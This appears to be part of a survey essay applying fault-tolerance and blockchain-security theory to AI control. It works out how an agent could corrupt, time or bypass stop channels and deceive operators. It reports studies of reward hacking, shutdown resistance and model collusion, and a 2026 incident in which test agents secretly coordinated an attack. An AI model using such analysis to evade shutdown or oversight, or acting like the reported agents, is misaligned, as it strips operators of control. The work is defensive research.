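The value of *J* can change during training. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also any answer that contains a certain word, which at first appears in 1% of wrong answers. *J* starts at 0.99, close to perfect. If the model learns to put the word in every answer, the checker accepts everything and *J* falls to zero. The initial error rate is a poor guide to this risk because the model can raise it during training.

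*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted such errors deliberately and found that neither the overall error rate nor *J* predicted the outcome well. Gupta and Joshi report a controlled arithmetic experiment in which a false positive triggered by the word "python" cut first-attempt accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, while one triggered by opening with "Certainly" held it at 64.3%. A third, which worked only half the time, did no such harm because the model gained too little from it.

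Similar failures occur with checkers that nobody has sabotaged. When one language model judged another's answers, 94% of the answers became just the words "Thought Process:". Further training can stop known tricks from fooling a judge, but in one study new tricks still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Not every flaw leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that were naturally too lenient. As the theory predicts when *J* is positive, the share of reward that went to false positives did not grow during training. In one run, however, nearly half of this reward went to programs with real bugs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find the error and repeat it. This is the distinction between a truth-seeker and an attacker, although here training finds the error without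 anyone needing to intend an attack.

### Rewarding agreement

Some developers train a model without an answer key by rewarding each answer that matches the majority of the model's own answers to the same question. The votes all come from the model being trained, so they aren't independent channels. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins 71% of seven-vote rounds. Training then makes that answer more common, so it wins even more often in the next round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward the model converges on the answer it was most likely to give at the start, whether or not it was correct.

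*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) observed the result in long training runs, where the model's agreement with itself rose suddenly while its accuracy on other questions collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of a model that had learned to answer "0" to science questions regardless of their content. Its working for a chemistry problem correctly reached 68.4 grams, but its final answer was still 0, and it received full reward because all its other attempts also gave 0.

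The method can still work for a while. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which it raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 12.9 to 40.2. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because when the majority was wrong, most of the other wrong answers differed from it and correctly received no reward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says that researchers have not settled when such training succeeds, and examines whether the errors share a component across many questions. Shared errors keep pushing the model in the same direction, as the corrupted workers' updates did.

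A little outside information can prevent the collapse. In one study in the survey, labeling a fifth of the problems with correct answers was enough when the trainers targeted specific problems, but not when they picked problems at random. These labels serve the same purpose as the safe states in Theorem 19, as long as the model cannot influence them.

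## 1997 to 2026: When the controlled agent chooses how many channels to corrupt

A guarantee that holds for up to *f* corrupted channels still holds when the adversary is the controlled agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from corrupting *f* + 1. When the agent chooses how many channels to corrupt, the guarantee is more useful for showing the minimum number it must corrupt for an attack to succeed.

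### The price of corruption

Suppose an agent stops when at least *k* of its *n* channels report "stop". To keep running after a stop order, the agent must leave at most *k* − 1 channels honest, so it has to corrupt at least *n* − *k* + 1. To force a halt that nobody ordered, an adversary has to corrupt at least *k*.

Some channels are harder to corrupt than others. Suppose corrupting the seven channels takes the agent 1, 1, 2, 3, 10, 10 and 10 days of work that it could have spent on its own goal. The price of corruption is the fewest total days of work the agent needs to decide the output.

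| "Stop" reports needed | Days to suppress a stop | Days to force a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 17 |
| 7 | 1 | 37 |

Under a majority rule, the agent corrupts the four easiest channels, which takes 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 days. It leaves the other three alone, so making each of those take 1,000 days would not increase the total. Each day of difficulty added to one of the four easiest channels adds a day to the total, until that channel is as hard to corrupt as the other three. Raising all four to 10 days requires 33 added days and brings the total to 40. All seven channels are then equally hard to corrupt, so the designer has to strengthen them together, and seven more added days raise the total by only four.

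The designer could also ignore the four channels that are easier to corrupt. Subverting a majority of the other three takes 20 days in either direction, almost three times as long as subverting a majority of all seven. No rule can make both forcing a halt and suppressing a stop take more than 20 days. Suppose two of the three harder channels (20 days to corrupt) report "stop" and the other five channels (17 days) report "run". If the rule stops the machine, an adversary can force a halt by corrupting the first two. If the rule lets it run, the agent can suppress a stop by corrupting the other five. The drawback of using only three channels is that they tolerate one accidental false report instead of three.

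Whether 20 days is enough depends on what the agent stands to gain. In the earlier shutdown example, running was worth 100 to the agent, and an even chance of a stop order reduced that to 50. If those units are days of work, an agent that spends 7 days disabling the vote is left with 93. An attack is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 50 days, so the agent would not be deterred even by a rule that forced it to corrupt all seven channels, which would take 37 days.

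### Channels that fall together

Adding up the days of work needed to corrupt each channel assumes that work on one channel doesn't help with another. Desmedt, Wang and Burmester (2005), in *A Complete Characterization of Tolerable Adversary Structures for Secure Point-to-Point Transmissions*, call the related assumption of independent faults unrealistic for computer viruses. The ILOVEYOU virus spread only to Windows machines, and an earlier internet worm only to Unix machines. A hacker who can exploit a weakness in one platform can attack many, perhaps all, of the computers on it almost as easily as one. If the four easily corrupted stop channels run the same software, and the agent can find a flaw in it in a day, then it needs 1 day instead of 7 to control a majority vote.

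One remedy is to count platforms instead of channels. Desmedt and colleagues colour each machine by its operating system and assume the adversary can compromise every machine of a limited number of colours. If each channel depends on only one platform, a single receiver needs more than twice as many platforms as the adversary can compromise, so seven channels on three platforms are no safer than three channels.

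A channel that passes through several machines depends on all their platforms. If an adversary can corrupt any two of five platforms, a network can need as many as ten paths to ensure that at least one avoids both.

### A list instead of a number

A more general approach is to list the sets of channels that an adversary can corrupt together. Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer introduced these lists, called adversary structures, in 1997 for multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. If a set is on the list, so are all its subsets. The usual threshold is the special case that lists every set of up to *f* channels.

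Two conditions on the list replace the counting bounds:

- One receiver can reliably learn an order if and only if no two listed sets together cover all the channels. Desmedt and colleagues prove this for networks with shared relays, where no two listed sets may together block every path.
- Parties without signatures can reach agreement if and only if no three listed sets together cover all the parties. This follows from a result of 1997 that Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, summarise and extend.

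If the list contains every set of up to *f* members, these conditions become *n* > 2*f* and *n* > 3*f*.

Suppose channels 1 to 4 share software, so the adversary can corrupt them together, but it can corrupt channel 5, 6 or 7 only if it corrupts no other channel. The list of sets it can corrupt then consists of {1, 2, 3, 4} and its subsets, {5}, {6} and {7}. A majority vote fails because the first set contains four of the seven channels. But any two sets on the list together leave out at least two channels, so some other rule must work.

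The proof by Desmedt and colleagues gives a rule for deciding which order to accept. The machine accepts "stop" if the channels that report something else (the dissenters) form a listed set, and it applies the same test to "run". After a "stop" order, only corrupted channels can dissent from "stop", so the dissenters are on the list and the machine stops. After a "run" order, corrupted channels may report "stop", but every honest channel dissents from it. If these dissenters also formed a listed set, that set and the set of corrupted channels would together cover all seven channels, which the condition rules out. The machine therefore does not accept "stop".

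If channels 1 to 4 report "run" and channels 5 to 7 report "stop", the machine correctly stops, even though more channels reported "run", because {1, 2, 3, 4} is on the list and {5, 6, 7} isn't.

With the same list, seven parties could reach agreement without signatures even if four of them were traitors, while the ordinary bound allows only two. The sets {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5} and {6} together still leave out party 7. In effect, the first four parties count as one, which gives the smallest solvable case from 1982, with four parties and one traitor.

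Lists of the sets of channels an adversary may corrupt can become too long to manage. Hirt (2016), in *Compact Adversary Structures*, notes that natural lists grow exponentially with the number of parties. Seven channels have 128 subsets, which an engineer could check one by one, but forty channels have about a trillion. Fitzi and colleagues also prove that for some lists, no polynomial in the number of parties bounds the work of any protocol.

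### Sets that the designer did not list

An adversary structure is still an assumption, and an agent may find a way to corrupt a set of channels that isn't on the list. The guarantee then no longer holds, just as a majority vote's guarantee fails when four of seven channels are corrupted. But checking the reports against the list can sometimes reveal the problem. In the example, 19 of the 128 possible patterns of seven yes/no reports fit "stop", 19 fit "run" and 90 fit neither. Any of those 90 patterns shows that the list was wrong or that the honest channels disagreed. A majority vote gives no such warning because it returns an answer for every pattern.

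Suppose the machine stops whenever the reports fit neither order. To keep it running after a stop order, the agent has to corrupt enough channels that the remaining honest ones form a listed set. It could corrupt channels 5, 6 and 7 in 30 days of work, or it could corrupt channels 1 to 4 in 1 day through their shared flaw and two of the others in 20 more. The agent therefore needs at least 21 days, compared with 1 day under a majority rule. Forcing a halt takes 11 days, since corrupting one of the first four channels and one of the last three is enough to produce a contradiction.

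A list that was correct at installation may become outdated. Channels 5 and 6 might later receive the same software update or be assigned to the same technician, and an agent with some influence over maintenance could help bring this about.

### Parties that weigh costs

A price deters only an adversary that weighs it against the gain. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) modeled parties that make this comparison. They were designing a backup service whose users, such as students in a dormitory, store one another's files. Any student might cheat to save disk space, so the designers could not reasonably assume that only a few computers would depart from the protocol.

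The BAR model has three kinds of party. Byzantine parties may do anything. Altruistic parties follow the protocol even when it is against their interests. Rational parties depart from it only when that benefits them, according to a utility function the designer knows.

The backup service works without altruists if at most (*n* − 2)/3 of the *n* computers are Byzantine and the rest are rational, so a group of eight can include two malicious computers and six selfish ones. The protocol makes cheating unprofitable for the selfish ones. If a computer signs a promise to keep a file and later returns a signed message with the wrong data, the two messages prove its guilt, and the others can punish it. Silence is harder to prove, so the others stop serving a computer that fails to send expected messages, and they give extra work to one that answers late. When a computer can choose between two messages,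 the protocol balances the resources needed to send each, so that sending the wrong one saves nothing.

A controlled agent may not count as rational in this sense. Aiyer and colleagues class a party as Byzantine if it pursues a utility function that the designer doesn't know, such as one that values harm to the system. Rational parties that collude also count as Byzantine. If an agent has uncertain goals and coordinates several corrupted channels, the model's only protection is the usual kind of limit on how many parties are Byzantine.

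The model better fits the people and companies that maintain the channels. A contractor paid to check a channel every day will probably check it once a month if that saves money and nobody tests whether the daily checks happen. The skipped checks could make the channel easier for the agent to corrupt, even if nobody intends to help the agent.

### What an attack on a blockchain costs

Research on blockchains has estimated how much money corruption costs an attacker. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. In Bitcoin, which uses proof of work, voting power comes from computing power. In Ethereum, which uses proof of stake, it comes from coins that participants lock up as a deposit. An attacker with a majority of Bitcoin's computing power can rewrite recent transactions and spend the same coins twice.

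The economist Eric Budish set out the basic argument in 2018 in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* and developed it in *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024). He thinks Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, was wrong to treat security as 1980s research did, as a property that holds whenever the attacker has less than a certain share of the voting power. That approach is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers. When anyone can buy voting power, security depends on whether buying a majority would be profitable.

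Competition among miners, who supply Bitcoin's computing power, pushes their spending up to roughly what the system pays them. An attacker has to spend at least as much to outvote them, so the cost of an attack is tied to what the system pays miners while the attack lasts. Miners have earned about $36 million a day in recent years. By this reckoning, a day-long attack would cost about $36 million, and deterring one worth $1 billion would require daily payments about 28 times as high. Under ideal conditions for the attacker, the net cost is zero, because the attacker collects the payments that the honest miners would have received.

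Budish compares this with robbing a bank. A robber has to get past the guards and then police reinforcements, and may still go to prison. One police force and one set of courts can protect many banks cheaply. Bitcoin has only the equivalent of guards, so it needs a huge number of them. Budish estimates that an attack would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much if the attacker also lost its specialised equipment or its deposit.

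Stop channels protected only by the difficulty of corrupting them have the same weakness as Bitcoin, so their designer would also like some equivalent of the courts.

### Taking the attacker's deposit

Proof-of-stake systems try to punish attackers through slashing, which means confiscating the deposits of participants who sign contradictory records. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden investigate when a system can do this without harming honest participants in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024). The system has to identify at least some of the culprits, inform the honest participants before the attackers withdraw their deposits, and get those participants to agree on the penalty.

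If message delays have no known limit, attackers with a third of the voting power can escape slashing. They support one record with half of the honest participants and a contradictory one with the other half, then sell their coins before the two halves can compare records. If honest participants may be offline at times, attackers with half the resources can escape slashing. They build a rival record in private and publish it later, and anyone who arrives afterwards can't tell which half was honest. A rule that punished one half would punish the innocent if the roles were reversed. When delays have a known limit and honest participants stay online, Budish and colleagues show that slashing can work against attackers with less than two-thirds of the deposits.

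In *Too Late to Slash*, Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) consider coalitions powerful enough to approve any block of transactions and leave out any transaction they dislike. A slashing penalty is itself a transaction, so such a coalition can keep it from being recorded until its members have withdrawn their deposits.

Chung and Liu-Zhang describe how such a coalition could form without its members first risking their deposits. The usual defence of slashing is that no coalition will form, because a participant would have to sign contradictory blocks, and so risk its deposit, to find out whether others would join. In Chung and Liu-Zhang's scheme, participants first register their willingness to attack through a public contract, and registering isn't evidence of signing contradictory blocks. If too few have registered by a deadline, there is no attack and nobody loses anything. If enough have, they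 attack together and block the penalties. Joining is then profitable if the attack yields any gain, however small compared with the deposits.

The construction is idealised and does not account for the possibility that an attack would make the attackers' own coins worthless. Penalties imposed from outside, for example by a court, might still work. But it still seems right that a penalty is a poor deterrent if the attackers can prevent anyone from imposing it.

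### An agent with nothing to confiscate

Only some of the assumptions behind these models carry over to a controlled agent.

| | Blockchain attacker | Controlled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attack | Computing power or coins, at market prices | Effort, time and the risk of detection |
| Gain | The sum it can steal | Further running, worth an unknown amount to it |
| Possible penalty | Loss of its deposit or equipment | Shutdown, or loss of something else it values |
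| Who imposes the penalty | The other participants, or a court | Whoever can still stop the machine |

The main difference is in the penalty. The obvious punishment for an agent that tampers with its stop channels is to shut it down, which is also what the stop order does. Suppose an attempt to corrupt the channels succeeds with probability *s*, and the operators shut the agent down if it fails. If the agent leaves the channels alone, it faces a stop order with probability *q* and keeps running with probability 1 − *q*. Ignoring the cost in effort, the attempt pays when

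*s* > 1 − *q*.

If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance of a stop order, it needs to be more than 99% sure of success before it acts. If it thinks the chance is 90%, it needs to be only more than 10% sure. Once the operator has given the order, any chance of success is enough. The threat of shutdown therefore deters the agent less the more it expects to be stopped anyway.

A real deposit would have to be something the agent keeps only if it submits. For example, the operators might promise to restart it later, but only if it has not tampered with anything. If the agent values running at 100, an obedient shutdown at 20 and a forced shutdown at 0, an attempt after the order is worthwhile only if *s* is above 20%. The promise works only if the agent values and believes it, and if someone outside the agent's reach can detect tampering. If reports of tampering travel over the same seven channels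 and the machine counts them in the same way, an agent that controls four can suppress those reports too.

### Waiting for a weak moment

The effort needed to corrupt enough channels can change from hour to hour, and an agent that can wait will need only the lowest effort rather than the average. Suppose the machine always needs four "stop" reports. A channel under repair can't send one, so the agent has one fewer to corrupt. If one of the three hardest channels to corrupt is offline, the effort falls from 7 days to 4. If all three are slow to pick up a new order, then until they catch up the agent needs to corrupt only one more channel, which takes 1 day. Scheduled restorations regularly create weak moments like these.

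An agent might also deliberately create moments when the system is vulnerable. Making a channel fail is usually easier than controlling what it reports, and technicians take failing channels out of service. A policy of retiring any channel that is often outvoted could be even worse, because once four of the seven channels were corrupted, the system would retire the three honest ones.

An agent can also prepare the attack without leaving false reports as evidence. The coalition in Chung and Liu-Zhang's scheme commits no offence until it is large enough to avoid punishment. Similarly, an agent could gain access to one channel after another while leaving each one to report truthfully. Comparing past reports with past orders would not reveal this preparation, though inspecting the channels' software might.

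Fitzi and colleagues distinguish parties that the adversary controls from those whose data it can only read. Reading a channel doesn't change the channel's vote, but it could help the agent know when to act by giving it advance notice of a stop order.

Operators can make it harder for the agent to choose when to resist a stop order by issuing frequent stop orders as drills and restarting the machine afterwards. If the agent can't tell a drill from a real order, it must either obey both or reveal its control during a drill. The method fails if the agent can tell them apart, for instance by reading the operators' calendar.

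### When nobody gives the order

An agent may not need to corrupt any channel. It could hide the evidence that would make the operator press "stop", or persuade the operator that nothing is wrong. All seven channels would then correctly report "run", and the machine would continue to do what the operator would have wanted to stop. Adding more channels would not prevent this.

None of the bounds covers this case, because they all start from the order that the operator gives. Lamport and colleagues' second condition requires loyal lieutenants to obey a loyal commander's order, even if someone has tricked the commander into giving the wrong one. Desmedt and colleagues define their adversary structures over every machine in the network except the sender and receiver, so the sender is honest by definition.

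The expiring permits described earlier are a good defence if the agent prevents the order by locking the operator out of the console, because the machine stops when new permits stop arriving. They don't help if the agent deceives the operator, who then willingly keeps issuing them.

More supervisors may help. Suppose any one of three supervisors can order a stop. The agent then has to deceive all three, but this may be no harder than deceiving one if they all rely on the same dashboard. In terms of an adversary structure, an agent that controls the dashboard can corrupt a set containing every supervisor. The designer therefore has to apply the conditions one stage earlier, to the channels through which the supervisors might learn that the machine is doing harm. For example, the supervisors could receive readings from instruments that the agent doesn't operate.

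Deception also limits how much work the agent needs to defeat the whole system. If the agent can deceive the operator with 5 days' work, raising the work needed to corrupt the channels from 7 days to 21 doesn't make the system any harder to defeat.

### Counting channels or putting them out of reach

A higher threshold can still make an attack harder, partly because each additional channel the agent must corrupt gives the operators another chance to catch it. If they detect each attempt 30% of the time, independently of the others, the agent has a 24% chance of corrupting four channels unnoticed and an 8% chance of corrupting seven. By the test above, an agent with a 24% chance of success would attack only if it thought a stop order more than 76% likely.

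The weak point in this argument is the assumption that attempts on different channels succeed or fail independently. If one flaw opens all seven channels in a single attempt, the agent succeeds 70% of the time however many channels there are. The estimates may also go out of date if the designer makes them for today's agent and later connects a more capable one to the same channels.

If an agent can reach every channel, *f* equals *n*, a single listed set covers everything, and no rule for combining the reports can help. Counting can still show the designer how many channels have to stay out of the agent's reach. A majority rule needs four of the seven. If any one "stop" report halts the machine, one is enough, but there will be more false halts. Fitzi and colleagues use similar reasoning in one of their proofs. If two sets together contain every party that an adversary can corrupt but don't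 cover all the parties, some party lies in neither, and the protocol can give that party the whole job.

Against a very capable agent, one channel it can't reach is probably worth more than many that are only hard to corrupt. An obvious candidate is a hard-wired button that cuts the power without going through any software. Whether the agent could still reach it, perhaps through its guards, depends on the building and staff, so someone has to check on site.

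## 2023 to 2026: AI systems as the voters

Three of the seven channels in the stop example are monitoring programs. A designer could replace them, or all seven, with AI models that watch the machine and judge whether it should stop. These models might detect harm that the operator has missed, which would help when nobody gives the order. But unlike a working wire, which always passes on what the operator sends, an AI model can be wrong even if nobody has corrupted it.

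### Four modules to survive one fault

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) applies the 1982 rule directly to AI models. The system runs 3*f* + 1 modules to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so it needs four to tolerate one. Every module receives the same input, such as a sensor reading or a user's question, and proposes an answer or an action. The modules run in isolation and can influence one another only through the vote. Since two models may word the same answer differently, the designer first reduces the possible outputs to a short list, such as "brake", "continue" and "swerve left".

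A separate voter can take the majority of the modules' outputs. If that voter works correctly, three modules are enough to tolerate one fault. Alternatively, the modules can run PBFT among themselves, and the system acts once 2*f* + 1 of them support the same output.

In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, a self-driving car has five modules. Four classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. They present this as the majority overruling a mistake, but the car would also drive on if the fifth module were right. They suggest restarting or replacing a module that often disagrees with the others, which could remove the best one.

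The design depends on the modules failing independently. deVadoss and Artzt state that the guarantee no longer holds if a single flaw can affect more than *f* modules, and they recommend different architectures, training data, hardware and vendors. They cite the Space Shuttle, which had four computers running the same software and a fifth running software written by a separate team. They also warn that modules with the same flawed objective could all agree on a bad decision. The paper reports no experiments.

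The shared input is also a weak point, like the supervisors' shared dashboard. If a controlled agent can write part of that input, such as a log file, it can mislead every module at once.

### Seven models, six of them "malicious"

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) claims that groups of language models can tolerate more faulty members than the classical limit of one-third. The researchers connected seven models in various networks, called up to six of them malicious, and let them exchange answers to school mathematics problems and a safety test. When every model could communicate with all the others, a majority vote after the exchange was right on 90% of the mathematics questions and 80% of the safety questions, even with six malicious models.

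The malicious models were weaker models. In one group of seven, for example, the honest model was GPT-4o-mini and the six malicious ones were GPT-3.5-turbo. Each test had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. Before the models exchanged anything, 44 of the group's 70 answers to the mathematics questions were right. At most ten of those came from the honest model, so the malicious models gave at least 34 right answers out of 60, though a real adversary would have had no reason to give any.

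The safety questions are better evidence that discussion helps. Of 70 answers, 19 were right before the discussion and 52 were right after it. But the result depended heavily on the network. When all messages had to pass through one of the weaker models, the final vote was right on only 10% of the safety questions.

Zheng and colleagues then gave more weight to confident answers. In one version, each model reported its own confidence. In another, a small program trained on answers marked right or wrong estimated the confidence from the model's internal activations. With the second version and a fully connected network, the six models that were wrong switched to the seventh's correct answer on every question.

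That is useful when the wrong models actually have lower confidence. An adversary could make a corrupted model report complete confidence, and if it controlled the computer running the model, it could also supply false activations. If it controlled six of the seven channels, no rule for weighing the reports could help, so these experiments don't contradict the classical bound. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) also uses weak models as its faulty members, but labels them "non-adversarial Byzantine", which distinguishes them more clearly from models controlled by an adversary.

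### Groups that fail to agree without a saboteur

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether a group of AI models could agree on a number. Each model started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, it sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of the group voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A group succeeded if all its honest members ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

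In 600 runs with no saboteurs, the groups succeeded only 41.6% of the time.

| Runs without saboteurs | Success |
|---|---|
| Smaller model (8 billion parameters) | 15.8% |
| Larger model (14 billion parameters) | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Larger model, warned that there might be saboteurs | 59.1% |
| Larger model, not warned | 75.4% |

Berdoz and colleagues then combined eight honest copies of the larger model with one to four saboteurs instructed to keep the honest copies from agreeing. They ran each combination 25 times. A single saboteur made the success rate collapse. Most failed groups ran out of time, and few settled on an invalid number.

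The classical results would not have predicted this. The saboteurs had to send everyone the same message, so all the honest members received identical lists of numbers. Ordinary programs could have agreed in one round by taking the median of that list (or the lower of the two middle values), even with four saboteurs among twelve members. The eight honest members always made up at least two-thirds of the group, so they could also have ended the game on their own. The median might have been a saboteur's number, which would have counted as a failure in this game, but it would have been within the range of the honest numbers.

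The bounds assume that an honest party follows the procedure exactly. A model that loses track of the proposals, or keeps voting to continue after everyone has agreed, counts as faulty in the classical sense, so a group without saboteurs may contain more faulty members than the bounds allow. Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models from one family and only one saboteur strategy, and stronger models would probably do better.

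Neither experiment's results matched the classical threshold. Zheng and colleagues' groups did better because their faulty members were not adversaries, and Berdoz and colleagues' groups did worse because their honest members had no reliable procedure. It seems sensible to have the models vote and ordinary software count the votes, as in deVadoss and Artzt's design.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a leaderless design in which evaluator models score the candidate answers and a robust rule combines the scores. Decisions took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were faulty, while in designs with a leader the time rose almost in proportion to that number. The decision can still be wrong, and corrupted evaluators can shift a score within the honest range, as corrupted workers can when many computers train one model.

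### Different models, the same mistakes

Different language models often make the same errors, so using models from several companies may not make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across another 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

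Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points in the larger group of models, and a shared base architecture added about 8 more. Both effects are modest compared with the gap between 42% and 13%, so using different vendors makes models' errors only somewhat more independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong.

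More accurate models were also more likely to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A vote among them may still be more reliable overall because each model makes fewer mistakes, but less of that reliability comes from having several models.

Shared mistakes also affect a model that checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that each model they used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. A monitor may likewise approve a harmful action because it shares the controlled agent's misunderstanding.

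A newer test suggests that the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison slightly favors the single model, since a designer needs an answer key to find out which model is best.

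Voting on multiple-choice questions normally works well partly because wrong answers are spread across several options. Suppose three of seven models choose the right answer out of four options, and the other four pick wrong answers at random. The right answer then has a two-thirds chance of getting more votes than any other option, even though most of the models are wrong. If all four choose the same wrong answer, that answer wins by four votes to three.

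*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and excluding questions whose answers might have been in their training data didn't lower it. The paper cites earlier research that found a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the correlation would arise even between good forecasters with separate information, because if both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 70 points in the same direction. The 0.77 average therefore overstates how much the models have in common.

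### What shared mistakes do to a majority of seven

Suppose each of seven models answers a yes/no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, four or more are wrong on only 0.27% of questions.

Now suppose that on a share *c* of the questions, all seven give the same answer because they share the same reasoning, and that on the rest they err independently. The correlation between any two models' errors is then exactly *c*, and the majority is wrong with probability

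0.1*c* + 0.0027(1 − *c*).

Adding models shrinks only the second term. If *c* is 0.2, the error rate cannot fall below 2%, however many models are used.

The table also includes cases where some of the seven models are corrupted and always vote for the wrong answer. In those cases, *c* applies to the remaining models.

| Correlation *c* | Majority wrong, none corrupted | Two corrupted | Three corrupted |
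|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 8.1% | 34.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 8.5% | 29.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 9.1% | 22.2% |
| 0.77 | 7.8% | 9.6% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Seven models with a correlation of 0.2 do only slightly better than three independent models, which would be wrong 2.8% of the time. With a correlation of 0.77, the seven do only slightly better than a single model.

In the last column, the vote can be wrong a third of the time even though *n* > 2*f* holds. When three models are corrupted, the other four must all be right, and the bound guarantees a correct vote only if they are. Correlation helps in this column because it makes the four more likely to be right together. These figures depend on the simple way the example correlates the models' errors, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often four or more are wrong at once.

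### Making collusion hard

Models that vote might also cooperate deliberately against the people who rely on them. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can readily prevent this, even when each system is far more capable than a person and none is trustworthy by itself. His argument rests on six pairs of conditions. He says Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

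| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| Plans that work if only some collude | Plans that fail if anyone defects |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Limited routes for information |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Single decisions and little visibility |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge of it |

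Drexler points out that designers have ordinary reasons to want the conditions on the right. Several competing systems produce better proposals than one, and a variety of critics catch more errors. A system that handles each problem without remembering earlier ones gives more stable results and has no history of cooperation to build on.

A majority vote doesn't meet the condition about defectors, because four colluding models out of seven can outvote the other three. Suppose each of seven models would independently join a plot with 80% probability. At least four would join 97% of the time, but all seven would join only 21% of the time. A rule that stops the machine whenever any one model objects is therefore much harder to subvert, but it also causes more false halts. If the seven are copies that always decide alike, all of them join 80% of the time, and the rule is no harder to subvert than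 a majority vote.

Drexler relies on a lone dissenter's veto, whereas deVadoss and Artzt let a majority overrule the dissenter. A majority vote protects against one broken module, while a veto protects against several colluding ones. deVadoss and Artzt also let designers require unanimity for extremely sensitive actions, which would give each module a veto.

It is less certain whether real systems would meet Drexler's conditions. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that models from different companies are less diverse than they look, although models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily share goals. *Colosseum* (2026) gave groups of language-model agents cooperative tasks and looked for coalitions that served themselves at the group's expense. It reports unprompted collusion across nineteen models, in both the agents' actions and their messages to one another. Another language model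 judged the messages, so those results are somewhat uncertain, as with any AI judge.

How a monitor responds to stop orders may matter too. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models interfered with their own shutdown up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to.

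### Agents that were supposed to be separate

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

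This incident is relevant only to the assumption that separate agents will behave independently. The agents were not voting in an agreement protocol, so the incident can't show whether one would have worked.

Most of the agents were probably copies of one model. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, names an unreleased internal model as the main one involved and estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. In an adversary structure, seven copies of one model would effectively count as a single channel.

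The incident is weak evidence against Drexler's argument, because the agents were similar, communicated freely and could watch one another's work over several days. It is stronger evidence that a designer can try to restrict communication and fail. Having many agents did not protect against the attack, since it needed only some of them.

The figure of 700 should also be compared with the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started. METR's count of 1,200 includes only those that used the shared message board, and we can't tell from it how many of the others would have joined if they had found the board.

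The investigation also had an independence problem. METR's team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. To classify the transcripts, the team used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.
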